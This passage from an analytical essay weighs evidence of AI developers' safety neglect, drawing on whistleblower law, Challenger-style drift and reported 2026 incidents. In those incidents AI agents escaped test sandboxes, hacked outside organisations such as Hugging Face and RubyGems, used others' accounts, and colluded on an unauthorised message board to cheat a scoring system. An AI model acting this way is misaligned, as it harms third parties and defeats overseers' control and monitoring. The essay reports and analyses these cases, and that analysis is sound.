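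California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, narrowed this gap. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a violation of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

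Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send them monthly updates on any investigation. They must normally share the reports with senior managers at least every quarter, which should reduce the chance that a concern never reaches them. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

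The act may not cover an engineer who has no responsibility for safety and discovers a problem by chance, who would then have to rely on the older, general law. Journalists also aren't on the act's list of recipients for protected disclosures, so it wouldn't protect an employee for talking to Axios or writing an essay like Robinson's.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report to the authorities, and sometimes those who disclose publicly, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public or the authorities have failed to act. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential online reporting channel in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a developer.

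The United States had no comparable federal law for AI employees when California's act took effect. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Federal securities law does offer some protection to employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Since Anthropic went public, this protection could cover an employee who reports that the company misled investors about its safety work.

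Companies can go further than the law requires. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public or from disclosing that the agreements exist.

Little is known about how often employees use these channels. xAI dismissed Kim before California's act took effect, so his case can't show how well the act's new protections work. The attorney general's annual summaries of employee reports begin in 2027 and will contain only anonymous totals. A small total could mean that employees have few concerns, that companies resolve them internally, or that employees don't trust the channel. Publishing how many employees at each company are eligible to use the channel, and how many know it exists, would make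 the total easier to interpret.

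## Incidents as evidence

Some safety failures become public without any employee speaking up, because they affect people outside the company. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) got into other organisations' systems without permission while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were training or testing them. Careful developers have accidents too, and outsiders can count only those that somebody reveals, so a break-in may not be much firmer evidence of neglect than a thin system card or an angry resignation.

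### Luck and exposure

Suppose 10 percent of neglectful developers and 5 percent of careful ones have a serious incident in any year. An incident is then evidence of neglect with a likelihood ratio of 2. If eight out of ten developers are careful, they will average 0.4 incidents a year in total and the two neglectful ones will average 0.2, so two out of three incidents will happen at a careful developer. A year without an incident is almost uninformative (a ratio of 0.95), and even five such years in a row have a ratio of only 0.76.

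A single incident would be strong evidence of neglect if neglect made incidents 20 times as likely. But nobody knows how much more likely neglect makes incidents at AI developers, and this is hard to estimate from events that happen to a company once in ten or twenty years.

The number of break-ins by AI agents that a developer finds depends on how much testing it does. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs. If a developer with the same weaknesses had done only 20,000 runs, it would have had a 65 percent chance of finding none.

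Most of the known break-ins happened while developers were testing how well their models could hack. Developers run these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so one that skipped them would have avoided those incidents by doing less safety work. A fair comparison would divide each developer's incidents by its number of test runs, but outsiders rarely know that number.

### How disclosure distorts the count

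Suppose one developer has four incidents and discloses three, while another has ten and discloses two. To outsiders, who see only the disclosed incidents, the first developer looks worse, even though the second had more incidents overall.

Now suppose these figures are typical. Careful developers average four incidents a year and disclose 75 percent of them, while neglectful ones average ten and disclose 20 percent. Outsiders will then see an average of three incidents at a careful developer and two at a neglectful one. If the yearly numbers vary by chance around those averages (a Poisson distribution), seeing k disclosed incidents has

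likelihood ratio = e × (2/3)^k

where e is about 2.72. An observer who starts with a 30 percent suspicion of neglect should lower it to 26 percent after three disclosures, but raise it to 34 percent after two and to 54 percent after none.

That result depends on neglectful developers being much more secretive. If both kinds of developer disclosed half of their incidents, each further disclosure would multiply the odds of neglect by 2.5 instead of by two thirds. An observer who doesn't know how much a developer discloses can't tell whether another disclosed incident should count for or against that developer.

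### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three break-ins nine days later. Mann revealed a case at Meta in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, written for The Information and citing people familiar with the matter. Meta confirmed it on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed three break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) and Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

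Outside researchers uncovered two more OpenAI cases in September. Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, describe an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and the takeover of a German-language wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* dates both to May.

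In the table, "developer knew" means the date the company recognised that its agents were involved. Delays are ranges when an event's date is approximate, and a dash marks a date missing from these accounts.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Public knew | Who revealed it | Event to public | Developer knew to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 days for the earliest | 6 days |
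| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | Wall Street Journal, then Google | 110–140 days | 7–8 weeks |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | From 11 May | — | 11 September | Outside researchers, then OpenAI | 123 days | — |
| OpenAI, German wiki | May | — | Early September | Outside researchers | 3–4 months | — |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face (the attack), OpenAI (its role) | 10 days | 1 day |
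| Meta, one company | — | Late July | 5 August | The Information, then Meta | — | 5–15 days |

The late July dates come from Irregular, the testing company that worked with Anthropic, Meta and Google. It told Sabin it had notified all the relevant developers by then.

How quickly a developer notices an incident is evidence of how well it monitors its agents, and how quickly it then tells the public is evidence of its candour. Anthropic took 12 to 16 weeks to notice its earliest break-in but only six days to disclose it. Google learned of its cases from Irregular 7 to 13 weeks after they happened, then took another 7 to 8 weeks to confirm them publicly. That disclosure delay is more than twice as long as the known disclosure delays at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI combined.

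Google told the three companies and the federal authorities about the break-ins. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google didn't think they warranted public disclosure because they had caused no harm. It also didn't regard them as a failure of the model, which had stopped once it recognised that the targets were real. This policy is defensible for a single case, but if every developer followed it, the public would never hear about near misses, which are more common than disasters and so better for comparing developers.

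OpenAI was quickest to disclose its part in the Hugging Face attack, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI was much less open about the wiki. Bueno Rebolledo and colleagues say it kept the wiki secret while dealing with the aftermath of July's events.

It isn't clear when OpenAI learned about the attack on RubyGems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the Nightingale Collective, the nonprofit that traced the attack, understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that, if so, OpenAI either still couldn't find the attack in its own logs or had found it and decided not to tell the victim. Willison considers both bad, but only the inability to find it would be evidence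 about safety effort, since concealment would be evidence about honesty.

In the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, a mistake in Irregular's test setup left models connected to the internet when they shouldn't have been. Because the cases are not independent, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and they barely help an observer rank the companies. All three companies could still have checked the setup. Anthropic admits that testing the connections beforehand, or watching the logs live, would have exposed the problem sooner.

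### Counts that grow with the search

A developer that looks harder for incidents will usually find more. OpenAI, for example, would have a shorter public record of incidents if it had stopped looking in July. In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) mentioned "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's accounts. By late September it had notified dozens of organisations, including US government agencies. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the number later passed 100, with about 50 petabytes of data still to review. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes further cases.

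Not every notification means a serious breach. OpenAI says some organisations may conclude that the information its agents reached was meant to be public. Counting these cases together with the attack on Hugging Face would give a nuisance the same weight as a major intrusion.

Public databases can also distort the count. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that appears to list Meta's case twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to the other company's systems and classes them as harm, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. Both summaries are AI-generated.

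In principle, outsiders could estimate what share of its incidents a developer discloses by finding incidents themselves and checking how many it had already reported. If OpenAI disclosed 75 percent of its incidents, the chance that two found at random would both be undisclosed is 6 percent. If it disclosed 20 percent, the chance is 64 percent. The RubyGems and wiki cases were both undisclosed, which would favour the lower figure by about ten to one if they had been found at random. They weren't, because researchers look for unreported incidents, and rediscovering a reported one would hardly make news. The method could be used only if researchers recorded those rediscoveries too.

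### Whether the public depends on companies to tell it

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew about the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies chose to disclose them. They write that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation whose proposals for independent verification would address this problem, and Hadfield co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers.

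Their description fits Anthropic well. Two of the three organisations its models broke into had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

It fits the other two companies less well. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and announced it before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, so it might have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. Two days before publishing Freedman and Hadfield's article, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's case had come out through the press. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes Meta's own statement as "very brief and vague".

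The cases that emerged in September are further counterexamples. Researchers exposed the RubyGems and wiki attacks, and the Wall Street Journal exposed Google's case. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI's agents had reached non-public files on the national health system's website. Of the six cases in the table, only Anthropic's became public entirely by the developer's choice.

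This doesn't mean that outsiders find most incidents. The table would look the same if there had been 30 break-ins in 2026 and 24 had stayed secret. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that similar incidents had happened earlier without anyone making them public.

The discoveries also depended on luck. The agents that attacked RubyGems had put "oai" in the names of many of their files, and Meta's case came to light only because someone was willing to talk to a reporter. Freedman and Hadfield are therefore right that outsiders may not find these failures, though wrong that only companies reveal them. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) draws a similar conclusion in a letter to Meta and calls for federal disclosure obligations.

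Even when a developer tells the victims of an incident, the public may not find out. The Romanian outlet Gândul reports in *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* that OpenAI lets each affected organisation decide whether and when to disclose what happened, and that several have asked it not to name them. They may want to fix a weakness first or avoid embarrassment. An outsider's count of incidents therefore depends on their choices as well as OpenAI's.

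### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack is a good test of what outsiders can infer because OpenAI later published much of what its staff had seen beforehand. According to OpenAI's technical report, the behaviour began in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately started exchanging messages through an internal software service. By 26 May some had gained internet access they weren't supposed to have. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time, almost seven weeks before the attack.

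On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the software service had crashed, they discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they had found and told its manufacturer. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

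OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the 5 July problem didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen it in May. Vaughan described this kind of structural secrecy at NASA. A single failure like this could have happened at a company spending heavily on safety, but repeated failures to pass on warnings would suggest that nobody had the job of putting the warnings together.

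OpenAI first saw the connection on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. Its announcement the next day said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but didn't mention the signs from May and June. OpenAI disclosed those signs in its technical report on 26 August, and conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several of them.

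OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which may have encouraged the behaviour. When it later ran the automatic review system it uses in its products on records of the attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI hadn't used that system in the tests because it wanted to measure what the models could do without safeguards. That is a reason to switch off safeguards that block a model, but a monitor that only alerted staff would presumably not have affected the measurement.

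### The employees' e-mails

Two employees had warned top executives months before the attack, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026). In emails the newspaper saw, they worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

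OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development. In his reply, as the newspaper printed it, he didn't dispute the contents of the e-mails.

The e-mails are better evidence of neglect than the attack. They concern the work that was missing, and the executives cited the release schedule as their reason for not waiting. But the employees are anonymous, and readers have only The New York Times's description of the messages. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses to its readers.

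Reporters also tend to look for ignored warnings after something has gone wrong. If a careful company receives 20 safety warnings a year and has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly ignoring each one, it has a 64 percent chance of ignoring at least one. A neglectful company with a 40 percent chance of ignoring each warning is almost certain to ignore at least one. Finding at least one ignored warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, which raises a 30 percent suspicion of neglect to 40 percent.

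A pattern of ignored warnings would be much stronger evidence. The two employees told The New York Times that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company had dismissed each concern or acted on it too slowly. If a company dismissed five warnings out of five, the 5 percent and 40 percent rates would give a likelihood ratio of more than 30,000, assuming the decisions were independent and the five warnings were typical. Neither assumption is safe when the people choosing the examples are unhappy with how the company responded. OpenAI could answer the charge by showing an auditor every warning it received in the first half of 2026 and what it did about each.

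### What the independent investigation covered

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the only outside investigation that OpenAI had announced by August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

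They established that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, which supports OpenAI's account of why the attack happened. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and worked for days on ways to trick the scoring system.

It is much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI had neglected safety. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Before that period, the team had noticed the behaviour in May, on-call staff had let the test continue in June, and the software service had crashed on 4 July. For the decisions made then, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account and whatever employees tell reporters. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it handled the early signs.

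### What an outsider could have known in June

By the end of June, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all broken into outside systems, but the public didn't know that any of the three companies was responsible. An observer who compared their public records would have wrongly concluded that none of their agents had done this.

The RubyGems team announced on 12 May that it was dealing with a major attack. People who examined the files could have seen "oai" in their names, but anyone could have typed those letters. Willison is more convinced by the attackers' resemblance to the agents on the German wiki, which sought similar files by similar methods. Nobody could have made that comparison publicly until the wiki case came out in September.

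METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, examined 44 incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved and found frequent cheating on long tasks. One of its examples came from an Anthropic system card. A reader could reasonably have expected an agent to cause trouble outside a test before long, but had little reason to expect it at OpenAI in particular.

The evidence specific to OpenAI was mostly older. OpenAI had apparently not given its Superalignment team the promised computing power, and in 2025 the Financial Times had reported that it was cutting testing time. An observer who put the probability of neglect at 25 percent and gave these reports a combined likelihood ratio of 2 would have raised it to 40 percent. But OpenAI also had the second-highest score in the December 2025 AI Safety Index, ahead of Google DeepMind. Anthropic had the highest, but had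 just dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The worst public testimony by far was about xAI, which doesn't appear in the table.

In June, a careful outsider could therefore have been somewhat more doubtful about OpenAI than about Anthropic, but couldn't have clearly distinguished OpenAI from Google or identified it as the developer most likely to cause the summer's worst incident. Employees who knew about the message board, the internet access and the 27 June alert had much stronger reasons for concern.

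Hindsight makes incidents hard to judge fairly, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Jan Leike's 2024 complaint, for example, was about OpenAI's priorities and his team's computing power, but it is now easy to misread as a prediction that agents would escape from a test two years later. Even Cotra, whose job is to study such risks, called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

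Two safeguards against hindsight are to use only evidence dated before the attack, checking for the same evidence at other developers, and to ask how often similar signs lead to nothing. If OpenAI's monitoring tool raised 500 alerts in a quarter, letting the test continue after one of them might have been reasonable. But the staff who investigated on 27 June had stronger evidence than an alert, because they had found agents communicating and moving around the network in ways nobody had intended. By 5 July they knew that agents had taken over an internal service, so the decision to restart the tests two days later needs a better defence than that the danger was clear only in hindsight.

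Comparisons made after the attack have a similar weakness. Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, because of poor security and sloppy training, though he added that other companies weren't much better. OpenAI has the most known incidents, but it has also announced an unusually large search for them. Outside security researchers have since found serious flaws in its systems without relying on anything it disclosed. The security company Hacktron, for instance, found a way in that could have exposed employees' internal messages. These flaws are evidence of weak security at OpenAI, but they can't show that its security was weaker than its rivals' unless someone tries equally hard to break into theirs.

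## How organisations justify doing less safety work

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests, two days after discovering that its agents had taken over an internal service. The people who made that decision may have seen the danger and accepted it to keep to the schedule, or they may have believed they had fixed the problem. Researchers who study organisational failure have described how each can happen.

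One account treats managers as "amoral calculators", who break a safety norm if they expect to gain more than they lose. The Chicago teachers who cheated by changing pupils' test answers fit this description, because they must have done it deliberately. In the other account, drift, an organisation makes a series of small concessions, each of which looks reasonable, and its staff come to believe sincerely that much less safety work is enough.

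An outsider would look for different evidence of calculation and of drift. At a calculating company, a leaked memo might show that executives knew the risk. The company should also become more careful if fines rise or exposure becomes more likely. A drifting company's files contain properly signed approvals and no such memo. The threat of punishment affects its executives less because they don't think they are doing anything wrong.

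### How NASA came to accept a known fault

Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger disaster is the best-known study of drift. She began with the accepted explanation, that NASA managers under pressure to launch had knowingly broken safety rules, but changed her mind after reading records in the US National Archives. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, a summary for people who fight forest fires, Vaughan (1997) says the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. She calls the process behind it normalisation of deviance, in which breaking a safety norm gradually comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

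The joints of the shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals (O-rings) to hold back hot gas. Under the design, the rings weren't supposed to be damaged. When a shuttle came back with a damaged ring, engineers analysed the damage and decided the shuttle was still safe to fly, because a second ring would take over if the first failed. Vaughan considers this the critical decision. It turned a sign that the design wasn't working into something NASA could accept, and it set a precedent for later reviews.

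Similar damage on later flights then counted as normal, and slightly worse damage expanded what counted as normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, compared this growing body of experience to an elastic waistband. NASA also lowered the risk on paper by moving the joint from the highest risk category to one for parts with a backup, and by closing the problem in its tracking system in the month before the Challenger launch.

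Each warning about the space shuttle's O-rings was easy to explain away when it arrived. Sometimes engineers found and fixed a cause, such as a piece of lint on a ring, and the next few flights showed no damage. In January 1985, the worst damage so far followed three freezing nights on the launch pad, but nobody had evidence that the cold was to blame, and such weather seemed unlikely to return. By the middle of that year, the rings were eroding on every flight. A new way of positioning them had made erosion more likely, so the engineers expected it and took it as a sign that they understood the joint the rings sealed.

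NASA had promised Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself, which required frequent launches. After the fourth flight it declared the shuttle operational, as if the test period were over. As long as engineers had figures showing that the booster joint was safe, they couldn't hold up the schedule to find out why its O-rings were eroding. Nobody had to overrule them to keep the shuttle flying. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves repeatedly recommended flying despite the damage to the rings.

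### The burden of proof on the eve of the launch

NASA normally required engineers to prove that a launch was safe. Managers challenged their analyses, demanded figures and rejected intuition, which made it hard to launch on a weak argument. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, argued against launching the next morning because exceptional cold was forecast. Managers held that argument to the same standard, so rules meant to protect the crew made it harder to stop the launch.

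The engineers wanted no launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, which had also suffered the worst damage. Lawrence Mulloy, a NASA manager, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineers' hurriedly prepared charts were inconsistent. One set of data suggested that the rings would hold at 30°F, while another showed problems at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said later that he had no data to quantify his concern, only the knowledge that the cold was "away from goodness". Nobody had prioritised collecting such data, because earlier reviews had treated the cold as a minor issue.

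The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes a reversal of the usual burden of proof, in which engineers had to show that it was unsafe to fly. Such a reversal can change a decision even if nobody's estimate of the risk changes. Suppose the evidence suggests a 10 percent chance of disaster. If engineers must show that the chance is below 1 percent before a launch, the launch stops, but if they can stop it only by showing that disaster is more likely than not, it goes ahead.

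In a private discussion, four Thiokol managers reversed the company's recommendation. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. The engineers didn't know that NASA's senior decision-maker on the call had been listing the people he would need to contact to stop the launch.

Vaughan argues that if the managers had believed the launch was unsafe, they could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. This is good evidence that they were sincere, though the afternoon would still have been colder than the engineers' limit. Critics object that a team that put the crew first would have stopped when its own experts resisted. The managers' sincerity doesn't answer that objection, because NASA had for years been flying with damage that its own design standard ruled out. The Columbia board also insisted that individuals remain responsible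 for their actions, however much the organisation influenced those actions.

NASA changed many of its procedures after Challenger, but its safety standards gradually slipped again. Pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft, which the design didn't allow for. After 87 missions without a major accident, NASA had come to see the foam as a maintenance problem. When an unusually large piece struck Columbia in 2003, engineers asked for pictures of the damage. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which they couldn't do without the pictures themselves.

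### Excuses that a group accepts

The engineers Vaughan studied had an analysis behind each decision, even if it was incomplete, but organisations can also drift into doing less safety work with much weaker justifications. *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (Ashforth and Anand, 2003) describes three processes that keep wrongdoing going: a bad decision becomes routine, people develop justifications for it, and newcomers learn to accept it. The same processes could lead an organisation to keep skipping safety tests, even though that isn't usually corruption.

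*Business As Usual* (Anand, University of Arkansas) describes an American pharmacy company that overbilled Medicare, a public health insurance programme. Medicare was wrongly rejecting about 10 percent of claims, so an official at the company decided to submit every tenth claim twice. He reasoned that the company was taking only what it was owed. Long after he left, data clerks were still duplicating claims without knowing why. Similarly, an AI developer might drop a slow test for one urgent release and never restore it. Staff who joined later would inherit a checklist without the test and wouldn't know that anyone had removed it.

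*How Corruption is Tolerated in the Greek Public Sector* (2020) lists six of the justifications Ashforth and Anand identified. The right-hand column of the table gives invented examples of how each might sound at an AI developer.

| Rationalisation | Typical phrase | Possible version at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I had no choice" | Our rivals would build it anyway |
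| Denial of injury | "No one was harmed" | The last model shipped without this test and nothing happened |
| Denial of the victim | "They deserved it" | Anyone who misuses the model has only themselves to blame |
| Social weighting | "Others are much worse than me" | We still test more than our competitors |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "It saved the firm" | We can make AI safe only if we stay in the lead |
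| Metaphor of the ledger | "I was just getting even" | Our safety research has earned us some leeway |

Several of these justifications come from older work by the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza on how juvenile delinquents excuse themselves. Their list also includes condemning one's critics, according to *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, which studies how corporate decision-makers use such justifications. Musk came close to condemning his critics when he said that safety departments exist to reassure outsiders.

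Anand says rationalisations are "intended for internal consumption", so they need to convince only the group. A justification that sounds absurd to the public can therefore still persuade people inside a company.

Open disapproval doesn't necessarily stop a bad practice either. In the Greek study's 58 interviews with managers, many considered corruption wrong but tolerated it as part of everyday life. Staff at an AI developer could likewise complain openly about rushed testing and keep rushing it.

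### Why denial spreads

A group might be expected to correct its members' wishful thinking, since a few realists could point out the danger to everyone else. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, uses a mathematical model to show why this can fail even when everyone has seen the same bad news. People work on a joint project, and each receives

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

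Here θ is the value of the project, which can be negative, and α is the share of a person's result that depends on their own effort. Effort is either 0 or 1 and directly lowers a person's utility. While they wait for the outcome, people enjoy hope and suffer dread. When they get bad news, they can accept it or persuade themselves that all is well.

For example, let θ be 10 if the project is sound and −10 if it is dangerous, let α be 0.4, and let effort cost 1. Suppose the news is bad. A realist, who accepts the news, expects a result of 0 if the others also accept it and stop work, but −6 if they carry on, because most of the result depends on them. Someone in denial expects 10 in either case. Denial therefore raises the result a person expects by 10 points among realists and by 16 among people who are also in denial.

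Denial also lowers the person's real payoff by 5, with 1 lost to wasted effort and 4 to the extra damage it does to their own result. If a point of hope is worth 0.4 of a point of real payoff, the benefit of denial is 4 among realists, which is less than the loss, and 6.4 among deniers, which is more. The same people with the same news could therefore settle into either realism or denial.

In Bénabou's model, denial is contagious only if people's denial makes their colleagues worse off. This is plausibly true at an AI developer, where an engineer who accepts that an AI system is dangerous gains little protection from knowing this if colleagues go on training it. Bénabou also finds that denial spreads down from leaders, because employees usually depend more on their managers' decisions than managers depend on their employees' decisions.

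Bénabou's model explains why organisations protect dissenters in advance. Everyone can see the value of hearing bad news before it arrives, but once it does, they may all prefer to ignore the person who brings it. Experiments support one part of the theory, that people adjust their beliefs less after bad news about themselves than after good news. For organisations, Bénabou relied on case studies and official inquiries, because nobody had formally studied such denial across a whole firm.

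### Drift at AI developers

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, September 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It identifies four conditions that encourage drift: pressure to launch, false reassurance from past success, structural secrecy, and overseers who have lost their independence. It draws these from Challenger, Boeing's 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Operators there had learned to deal with small faults without reporting them, until what they did no longer matched the written procedures. When a valve stuck open, they misread what was happening in the reactor.

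Barkett and colleagues find all four conditions at today's AI developers, but their evidence varies in quality. For pressure and structural secrecy, they cite safety researchers who left and said publicly that products had taken priority. Their claim that the burden of proof has moved to people who urge caution, as it did at NASA, is less well supported, because they cite only general works on competition. One of these is Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which assumes that safety work slows a developer down and contains no evidence about how any developer approves a launch.

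The larger weakness is that all three of Barkett and colleagues' historical cases ended in disaster. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they concede that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Three disasters among 30 organisations that drifted this badly would mean a risk of 10 percent, while three among 3,000 would mean 0.1 percent, and we cannot tell from the cases which is closer to the true rate.

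A review of 33 studies found signs of normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, including oil, aviation and healthcare. This makes it more believable that it happens at AI developers too. But if it is that common, most cases presumably don't end in catastrophe, so finding it at a developer is a weaker warning than the Challenger disaster suggests.

Resignations and weakened safety policies are consistent with drift, but Barkett and colleagues accept that they are also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest using the timing of policy changes to check whether a developer revises its rules when it gets new safety information, which would suggest learning, or loosens them in response to competition, which would suggest drift.

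The timing of policy changes would be hard to use as evidence at the moment because rivals launch so often. At the launch rate assumed earlier, about 46 percent of dates fall within two weeks after a rival's launch, so three policy changes would all fall within such a period by chance about 10 percent of the time. Researchers would need data on many more changes, or documents showing what prompted each one.

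### "A less careful rival would get there first"

Anthropic cited competition in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher draws on the records of The Midas Project, a group that tracks developers' safety policies and how developers break them.

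The best defence of Anthropic's decision is that a pause by one careful developer may not prevent anything. Less careful companies would soon build similar models, and the careful one would have less money for safety research and less influence over industry standards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, adds that the pledge created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But testers have a strong incentive not to find a problem that would halt the whole company.

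Competition with a less careful rival can justify only limited cuts to safety work. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if the rival leads and 6 percent if the careful developer does. The careful developer's lead then reduces the risk by 4 percentage points. If it cuts safety work to keep up and its own risk rises to 9 percent, the reduction shrinks to 1 point, and at 10 percent it disappears. The cuts are therefore justified only if they leave the developer clearly safer than its rival, but developers know little about each other's safety work.

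In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Since they made the prediction before the event, it deserves more weight than later criticism. But it doesn't show whether Anthropic's reason was false, because commercial pressure and a sound argument can lead to the same decision.

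### "Problems are best found by releasing and fixing"

OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. The best argument for it is that millions of users will try things no test team would think of, and that it is safer to find flaws in weak models than in powerful ones. Laboratory tests alone could also give a developer false confidence.

Trial and error works only if failures are visible, small enough to recover from, and fixed before a more dangerous model arrives. If each generation of fixes halves the number of failures, but the average failure becomes three times as harmful, total harm rises by 50 percent per generation. David Robinson made a similar objection in his essay on OpenAI and concluded that "the time for trial and error is over", as The Indian Express reported.

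Releasing a model and then fixing it also can't address harm that happens before the release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before ordinary users could have found the problem. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it doesn't treat iterative deployment as a reason to release everything.

### "This is not a new model"

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, a twelvefold increase in the odds of a correct answer. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

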